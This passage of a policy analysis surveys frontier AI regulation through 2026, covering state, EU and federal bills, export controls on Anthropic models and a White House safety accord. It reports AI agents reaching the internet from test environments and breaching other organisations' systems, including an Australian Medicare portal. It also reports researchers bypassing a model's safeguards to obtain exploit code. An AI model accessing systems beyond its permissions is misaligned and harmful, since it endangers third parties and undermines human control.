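|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
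| Firms with the most duties | Any developer of such a model | Revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on computing | Revenue over $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety plan, report on new models | Safety plan, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety plan, file disclosures |
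| Incident report | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The maximum penalties in SB 53 are much lower than those in SB 1047. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of its duties.

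Some changes made the law stronger. An earlier version of SB 53 defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The final law lowered the threshold to more than 50, so it covers more risks. Large developers must also send the state's emergency agency summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill. That matters for loss of control, because a model could cause harm before the public gets access to it. But legislators also removed a requirement for outside audits, which would have started in 2030.

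### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with SB 53's after the technology industry lobbied against it. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) describes the compromise, in which Hochul signed the original bill in December and legislators agreed to pass her changes the following year. She signed it a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

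Hochul complained that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Businesses had made a similar complaint about "reasonable care" in Colorado's discrimination law. The complaint has some merit, since nobody knows what a judge would consider an unreasonable risk of a pandemic. But the amendments removed the release ban instead of defining "unreasonable risk". They also cut the fines by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and vagueness cannot explain that reduction.

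New York kept two provisions that are stricter than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, as they would have had under SB 1047. The law also creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, with broad power to write and enforce rules. The department can therefore add detail to the law without another vote, much as a bank regulator does. Legislators created this small piece of standing authority before any catastrophe. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it will be well into that year before there is enough experience to judge how the authority works (Davis Polk's *New York joins California*).

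Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the third state law on frontier AI, in May 2026. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls it the strongest such framework in the country. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* links the law to the failure of federal legislation. Opponents of regulation had spent a year successfully delaying federal rules, which gave states a reason to act and left developers with three state laws to follow and no federal one.

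### The European Union's duties for the most capable models

The EU AI Act adds duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the act uses to mean a risk of large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, and must reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

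These are duties of conduct. They have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the policy newsletter The Framework (2026), although developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The EU's duties on hiring software will start more than two years after those on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the diffuse-harm hypothesis predicts.

The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted in consultation with developers and campaigners. The European Commission published it in July 2025. Under the code, developers should assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

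The code is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way for a company to show that it is meeting its legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the act, but it still has to obey the act.

For the first year, the Commission could not punish developers for breaking these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

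No fine or forced withdrawal was widely reported in the first four months, but that is too short a time to conclude that the Commission is reluctant to impose them. Its first investigations under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, took about 13 months to produce fines.

The way these duties passed reveals more than their enforcement has so far. Supporters attached them to a bill that was likely to pass anyway, as supporters of the American chemical disclosure law of 1986 had done. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not cover general-purpose models. Legislators added the duties after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when the bill was already well advanced. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties with self-regulation, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. The European Parliament insisted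 on binding duties and mostly got them.

### China and South Korea

China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer a chatbot to the public, which is close to prior approval, the strictest kind of rule. The required tests mostly concern political content, discrimination and other unlawful output rather than catastrophic risk. Official guidance also discusses loss of control, but it does not bind companies.

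South Korea's AI Basic Act covers the most powerful systems more directly. If training took at least 10²⁶ operations and the system meets certain other conditions, the developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. But the largest fine under the act is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Congress has considered dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The main frontier AI bill in the House began in June 2026 as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft also covered cybersecurity, research and the workforce. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a commission of House Democrats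 opposed it within hours. Industry, civil society and labor groups objected too, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill on frontier models alone, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It uses SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and sorts developers by size:

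- Any developer of a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train must publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer that has also earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for an outside audit every year.
- A developer that has earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in three years must also hire a private assessor with a government licence, who reports at least every six months on whether its safeguards are adequate.

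The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting both the probability and the size of the harm. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is one in 50, the expected damage is $200 billion and the model fails. Assessors can rarely estimate such probabilities to within a factor of 20, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

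The strictest part of the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the Secretary can issue one without warning if the danger is too urgent to give notice. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. A company that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeys wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

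The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, for example. This would protect developers from improvised orders and give them hearings and court review. But it would also remove existing authority that might be useful in an unforeseen crisis, and an official could probably avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for the restriction.

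The act could also become obsolete because officials can raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

### The stronger bills of November and December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy drafted the SAFE AI Act, which they had already announced (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three.

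| | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, Trahan's revision | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Licensed private assessors | Private assessors | Government evaluators inside companies | Private assessors |
| Federal safety standards | For safety plans and assessors | None binding | Binding | Set through licensing |
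| Power to block a model | If the risk is imminent | Yes | Yes | Release needs a licence |
| Displaces stronger state laws | Yes | No | No | No |

Only MONITOR amounts to prior approval. SAFE comes close, and it goes further than the others in regulating research inside the companies. SAFE would let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities, or require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let the government ban fully automated AI research. SAFE would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

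The starting dates matter because the technology changes quickly. The July version of FRONTIER would allow emergency orders immediately and require companies to publish safety plans a year after enactment. Private assessments would start a year after the government licensed the first assessor with the capacity to take on a client. SAFE would also allow the government to halt a model almost immediately, but most duties would not apply for 18 months. If Congress passed SAFE in mid-2027, most of it would apply from the end of 2028.

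None of these bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Trump remained opposed to regulation, and *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) found little agreement among legislators.

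Every pending bill expires when a new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will then be in control, which should help the stronger versions get hearings and votes. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Maloy's support may matter more than that of another dozen Democrats.

### Preemption as the price of a federal law

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is the main thing a federal bill can offer developers. The June draft would have displaced some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill's preemption has no time limit. It would stop states from imposing their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, which would displace most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

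Like Trump's executive order, the July bill spares state laws that protect children. But in early 2026 the White House tried to stop an AI transparency bill in Utah that its Republican sponsor had presented as a child safety measure, according to Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill*. AI companies did not seem particularly worried by the bill, so industry pressure does not fully explain the White House's opposition.

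The newer bills leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. This may also make the bills harder to pass. A developer might accept strict federal duties in return for escaping 50 sets of state rules, but it has less reason to accept them if the state rules still apply.

### Why some developers support regulation

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and in 2026 it wrote a federal bill. Politico published a leaked draft in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. Outside assessors would have certified themselves, so they could have competed to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of mortgage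 securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could have blocked a model only by persuading a federal court, which would have decided every question without deferring to the department. The court would have had to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, but critics pointed out that the draft did not require it to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

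In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, though he opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

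If Sacks meant that large companies want to price out small rivals, as R Street fears, his accusation does not fit the leading bills well, because SB 53 and FRONTIER place their heaviest duties on the largest companies and exempt most start-ups. A compulsory wait could still protect an established company by preserving the current ranking, but it could also hold up the leader while others caught up.

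Other self-interested motives are better explanations than a wish to exclude competitors. A company that already publishes safety plans would have to change little to comply with a law requiring them, and the law would stop its rivals from saving money by publishing nothing. Preemption would spare it from stricter state laws. Anthropic also had reason to fear improvised federal action, because the government had restricted two of its models in June. Hashim reads the leaked draft mainly as the company's attempt to protect itself from a hostile administration.

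The companies may also be sincere. Anthropic's leaders have warned about catastrophic risk since they founded the company, and the delays in Amodei's plan would apply to its own best models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed his call for a slowdown in September. Each may believe that the race is dangerous but refuse to slow down alone because the others would overtake him. This is Olson's collective action problem among a handful of companies, and a law that binds all of them would solve it. But companies that only wanted to spend less on competition would also ask for such a law.

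An endorsement is weak evidence for or against a company's sincerity when the company gives up little by making it. Anthropic gave up almost nothing by supporting SB 53, and Amodei's plan requires no sacrifice until Congress acts on it. Lobbying hard for a bill that was about to pass and would delay a profitable model would be much better evidence of sincerity.

### The AI super PACs

Companies and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, reported raising more than $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It wants a single, light national framework for AI. Meta committed about $65 million to its own groups, which focused on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic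 gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Leading the Future's early results were mixed. In the March 2026 Illinois Democratic primaries, it backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Win rates are weak evidence of influence, because a committee can improve its record by backing candidates who were likely to win without its help.

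The money may matter more as a threat to other legislators than for its effect on any one contest. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress, as its first target. Other legislators learn from this that sponsoring a frontier AI bill can bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising. Few donors offer comparable sums to defend them, although Anthropic's contribution shows that one developer's money can partly offset another's. Transformer expects AI spending in the 2028 elections to be far larger.

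### Earlier than expected, and weaker

Catastrophic risk became prominent in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The EU enacted its duties of conduct about a year later, and California enacted its disclosure duties after 28 months. Colorado's first law on algorithmic discrimination took 62 months, counted roughly the same way from when that risk became prominent. No AI catastrophe had occurred when the EU and California acted, and a government that treated catastrophic risk purely as a diffuse harm would probably have acted more slowly.

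AI laws aimed at catastrophic risk passed partly because a few politicians took up the cause, as Muskie did with clean air. Scott Wiener returned after the veto with a new bill, SB 53. According to CalMatters, its supporters included a large union, the Service Employees International Union, and several groups worried about AI going rogue. The American rules also added little burden, because they mostly required what leading developers had already promised to do.

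The content of those laws fits the diffuse-harm hypothesis much better than their timing does. In both California and New York, legislators passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but companies objected and the ban did not survive. The final laws require developers to disclose and report, with fines too small to worry a large developer. A concern for flexibility could also have led to similar laws, since nobody yet knew which tests worked, but it explains less well why the fines fell so far.

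The EU is the main exception, because its duties go beyond disclosure and its fines could be large enough to matter to developers. EU legislators also overcame resistance from three of the largest member states. The exception is less convincing because the Commission has not used its powers against a developer that refused to comply.

Proposed American AI laws have become stricter since the summer of 2026. Hashim notes that the FRONTIER Act dates from July, when AI safety got much less political attention, and that demands for stricter rules followed a series of incidents involving rogue AI systems and public warnings from AI company employees. By December, members of Congress had drafted bills with licensing, binding safety standards and limits on automated research. Within about five months, near misses seem to have changed what legislators were willing to propose, though federal law has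 not yet changed.

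## Government action on frontier models in 2026

Congress passed no frontier AI law in 2026, but the executive branch acted several times. In June, it sent a developer a letter that cut off access to two of the world's most capable models within days of their release. At other times, officials asked companies for help and accepted their promises. The table lists the main steps, the power behind each and the danger officials seem to have had in mind.

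| Date | Who acted | Power used | Main fear | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Treasury and Federal Reserve | None, a meeting with bank chiefs | Cyberattacks on banks | No |
| 5 May | Commerce Department | Testing agreements | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse | No |
| 2 June | The president | Executive order | Cyberattacks | No |
| 12 June | Commerce Department | Export control law | Foreign use of cyber abilities | Yes, for 18 days |
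| Late June | The administration | A request to OpenAI | Cyberattacks | No |
| 29 September | The president | Accord with six companies | Misuse, and models entering outside systems | No |
| 3 December | Super Intelligence Force | Deadlines under the accord | The same | No |

### How payment systems drew in the Treasury

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview but held back a wider release because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting. They wanted banks to know about the risk and protect their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Semafor's *Fed, Treasury summon Wall Street chiefs over AI fears* (2026) adds that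 the failure of any bank they summoned could endanger the wider financial system. Many of the executives were already in Washington, which made a fast response easier.

*Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) traces Bessent's interest in AI partly to warnings about the Federal Reserve's "payment rails", the systems through which banks send each other money. One of them, Fedwire, carries more than $4 trillion on an average working day. If an attack shut it down, a bank with plenty of money might be unable to repay a loan due that afternoon, and the lender might then miss its own payments. This is a threat to market stability in the strict sense. Its first victims would be few, rich and organised, and the head of a large bank can get the Treasury secretary's attention in a way that a rejected job applicant cannot.

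In May an interviewer asked Treasury Secretary Bessent whether Americans should worry about AI hackers getting into their bank accounts. He said they should but did not mention any specific measures, according to PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks*. In an order of 2 June, the president then told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The order also put the Treasury first among the agencies that would design a testing process for frontier models (Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)).

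Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, cited by PPC Land (2026), suggests that the Treasury was involved because it was one of the few departments that still had enough capacity after the administration cut the government's cybersecurity workforce. If he is right, the Treasury's role is weaker evidence for the market-stability hypothesis than it looks.

### Financial authorities warned but did not bind developers

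On 7 July the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for dangers to the EU's financial system, and the Bank of England published warnings about AI. The ESRB expected frontier models to strengthen defences eventually but to favour attackers in the short to medium term, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). It also worried that Europe depends on AI companies based elsewhere. In August the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, raised AI in a letter.

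In the United States, Michelle Bowman, who heads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, also warned in September about the danger AI poses to banks, while praising its benefits (PYMNTS's *Fed’s Bowman Says AI Is Blessing and Threat to Bank Security* (2026)). Barr (2026), in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, said this was his fourth speech in a year devoted entirely to AI.

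These warnings had produced no known binding rule on AI developers by early December. The Financial Stability Board and the ESRB mostly make recommendations, and bank supervisors have little power over developers. Banks themselves were already subject to binding rules. Since 2022, American banks have had to report serious computer incidents to their regulators within 36 hours, and EU law has required banks to test their defences since January 2025.

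*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that US federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI, meaning software that takes actions on its own, from their guidance. State attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach. The exclusion matters less than it may seem, because guidance does not bind banks, and a bank whose AI agent lost customers' money would still face ordinary rules on safe management. But regulators who thought agents might cause the next banking crisis would probably have included them, unless they were preparing separate guidance.

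AI dominated a House hearing with Bessent in September, and members of both parties raised it, according to *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026).

In July a draft Treasury report raised a second concern about AI, warning of extensive damage to the economy if the AI market repeated the dotcom crash (PYMNTS's *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Shockwaves* (2026)). Officials who mainly fear a crash have a reason to avoid any order that might scare AI investors. Concern for market stability can therefore lead to stricter rules on models or to gentler treatment of the companies that make them.

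### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order of 2 June asked developers to let the government test their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got access. A draft had asked for 90 days, but the White House shortened the period after industry pushback, including from David Sacks, according to PPC Land. The order stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise compulsory licensing.

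Ten days later the government took a much stricter step. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

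On Friday 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone worldwide, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Wilfully breaching export control law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

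On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos again. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). He said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, plus staff and computing power for joint research.

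This technique probably did not justify a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, though it says the government's own AI testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But Mayer Brown thinks public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern. Officials probably had a reasonable worry about models of this kind but acted on a weak example.

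The order may also have been partly retaliation. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge blocked that decision in March. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) mentions speculation that the government was targeting the company again in June. Anthropic was not the administration's only concern, since it also asked OpenAI to limit its next release, though it did not order OpenAI to do so.

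### Is using a model an export?

The letter relied on two powers. One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require licences when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Yet the letter applied to all foreign nationals, including Canadians. It did not specify which military intelligence uses the models made possible, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review.

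The harder legal question is whether using a model from abroad counts as exporting it. When a user in Toronto queries a model, the model stays in an American data centre. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

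The department's best reply is that access to a model would give away some of the technology, because a rival can ask the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as releasing its source code, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to the code.

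A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, which gave the court less reason to decide the case. Members of the House had meanwhile asked what criteria the department was using and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global (2026)).

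Rescuing Silicon Valley Bank's depositors required approval from several authorities but took only about two days, so checks on emergency power do not have to slow its use.

### Earlier orders on chips and reporting

The government had used existing authority to regulate AI at least twice before. In August 2022 the Commerce Department wrote privately to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, requiring them to get licences to sell their best AI chips to China. About six weeks later it published general rules covering advanced chips and the machines that make them.

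In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies training the largest models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. No AI catastrophe had happened, and Congress had not passed a new statute.

| | Chip controls, 2022 | Reporting order, 2023 | Anthropic order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Export control law | Defense Production Act | Export control law |
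| Stated fear | Chinese military use | Security and safety risks from powerful models | Foreign use of cyber abilities |
| Who had to obey | Sellers of advanced chips and chip-making machines | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | One company |
| Burden | Prior approval, usually refused | Disclosure | Prior approval, in effect prohibition |
| How long it lasted | Years, with many changes | Under 15 months | 18 days |

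All three rested on laws about defence or national security. These laws let officials act early, but a president can undo an order made under them almost as easily as issue one. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in May 2025 his administration announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule that would have put export controls on model weights. The chip controls lasted longest. They targeted a rival that both parties distrusted and covered physical goods, which officials could stop from shipping. Just Security notes that private letters like the one to Anthropic often precede broader public rules, as they did with chips, but this time the department withdrew the letter.

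### When AI agents entered outside systems

During the summer, several developers disclosed that their models had reached systems they were not meant to access. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. In September, Anthropic attributed the Claude incidents to a misconfigured test, but also found that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. These were small failures of control, and none is known to have caused a catastrophe.

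In the case that most involved a foreign government, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal in June for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Australian officials did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began to plan tougher rules. Because officials heard about this near miss three months later, it is a poor test of how fast they react, but it does support a duty to report incidents.

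In response, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, some members of Congress drafted stricter bills, and the White House negotiated a voluntary accord.

The federal government responded to a disputed report about Fable's safeguards with a binding order within three days of the model's release. When AI agents carried out actual intrusions, which were closer to loss of control, it only asked for promises. Officials may have wanted to avoid repeating the June order, which had gone badly. Another possible reason for the milder response is that the first case raised the prospect of foreign attackers, while the second involved American companies' own mistakes.

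### The accord of 29 September and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump and executives from six companies signed the accord at the White House. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The accord asks for four layers of protection in each company, according to Mascellino:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that enter outside systems in unintended ways.
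- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks the controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

Banks use a similar arrangement, in which risk managers check the traders, auditors check the risk managers and the board hears from both. A bank supervisor can also punish a bank that ignores its auditors, but the accord gives no official similar power over AI companies. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised working with the companies instead of regulating them.

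On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its job is to coordinate among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

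The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

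These promises go further than some laws. If all six companies hire auditors this month, they will have done so more than three years before the audit duty that California dropped from SB 53 would have taken effect. Opponents of regulation can fairly cite this as evidence for a cooperative approach. But a company can choose a lenient auditor or drop the audits when competition gets tougher. A company that breaks a public promise might be sued for deceiving customers or investors, though vague promises are hard to enforce.

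### Does a new model need official approval?

No American law requires companies to get approval before releasing a model. Tom's Hardware noted, when reporting the White House's plans, that the government had no legal authority to require a pre-release review, and the June order did not create any. Yet the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* makes a similar argument about Gold Eagle, a federal programme that influences which partners get the best models first. The White House says the programme is optional.

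The best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI. In late June, at the government's request, it released new models only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". The company complained publicly that such limits keep the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend against cyberattacks (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*), but it accepted the limits as a temporary step towards a wider release.

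According to Axios, OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before the government acted against Anthropic, so the June order cannot fully explain the cooperation. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that developers also saw cooperation as a way to prevent "more draconian steps".

A voluntary request can work almost like a rule. Suppose a new model would earn $20 million a day. If the developer agrees to a 14-day delay, it loses $280 million. If it refuses, there is some chance that the government will find a legal reason to suspend the model for 60 days, which would cost $1.2 billion. Cooperating has the lower expected loss if the developer thinks that chance is above 23 percent (280 ÷ 1,200). Before 12 June 2026, most companies would probably have estimated a much lower chance. The order against Anthropic gave them a reason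 to raise their estimate, even if a court would eventually have struck the order down.

Official approval is not legally required, but the government had real influence over who first got access to models with strong cyber abilities, and when. Nobody outside the review process knows how far this influence extends. The companies in the process, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, know the framework's details, but the White House has not published it (AI Now Institute). A large developer's public refusal to comply would be the best test of the government's influence.

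Both supporters and opponents of regulation dislike this arrangement, for different reasons. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, said in May that government sign-off would arguably be more intrusive than the Biden policy Trump had scrapped. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to regulate frontier risks so that no president controls releases alone. Anthropic also asked for its commitments to become law and apply equally to every frontier developer. With a published rule and a right of appeal, companies would at least know what they have to do.

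### National security fits best

The diffuse-harm hypothesis does not explain the June order, a costly rule issued before any catastrophe and without public pressure. It better explains the rest of the year. The White House cut the testing period from 90 days to 30 after companies objected, and the accord contains little that developers would strongly resist.

The market-stability hypothesis explains who raised the alarm and why they got attention so quickly. Bessent and Powell dealt directly with a few large banks before most voters had heard of Mythos. But the financial authorities then mostly gave advice, and export-control officials issued the binding order.

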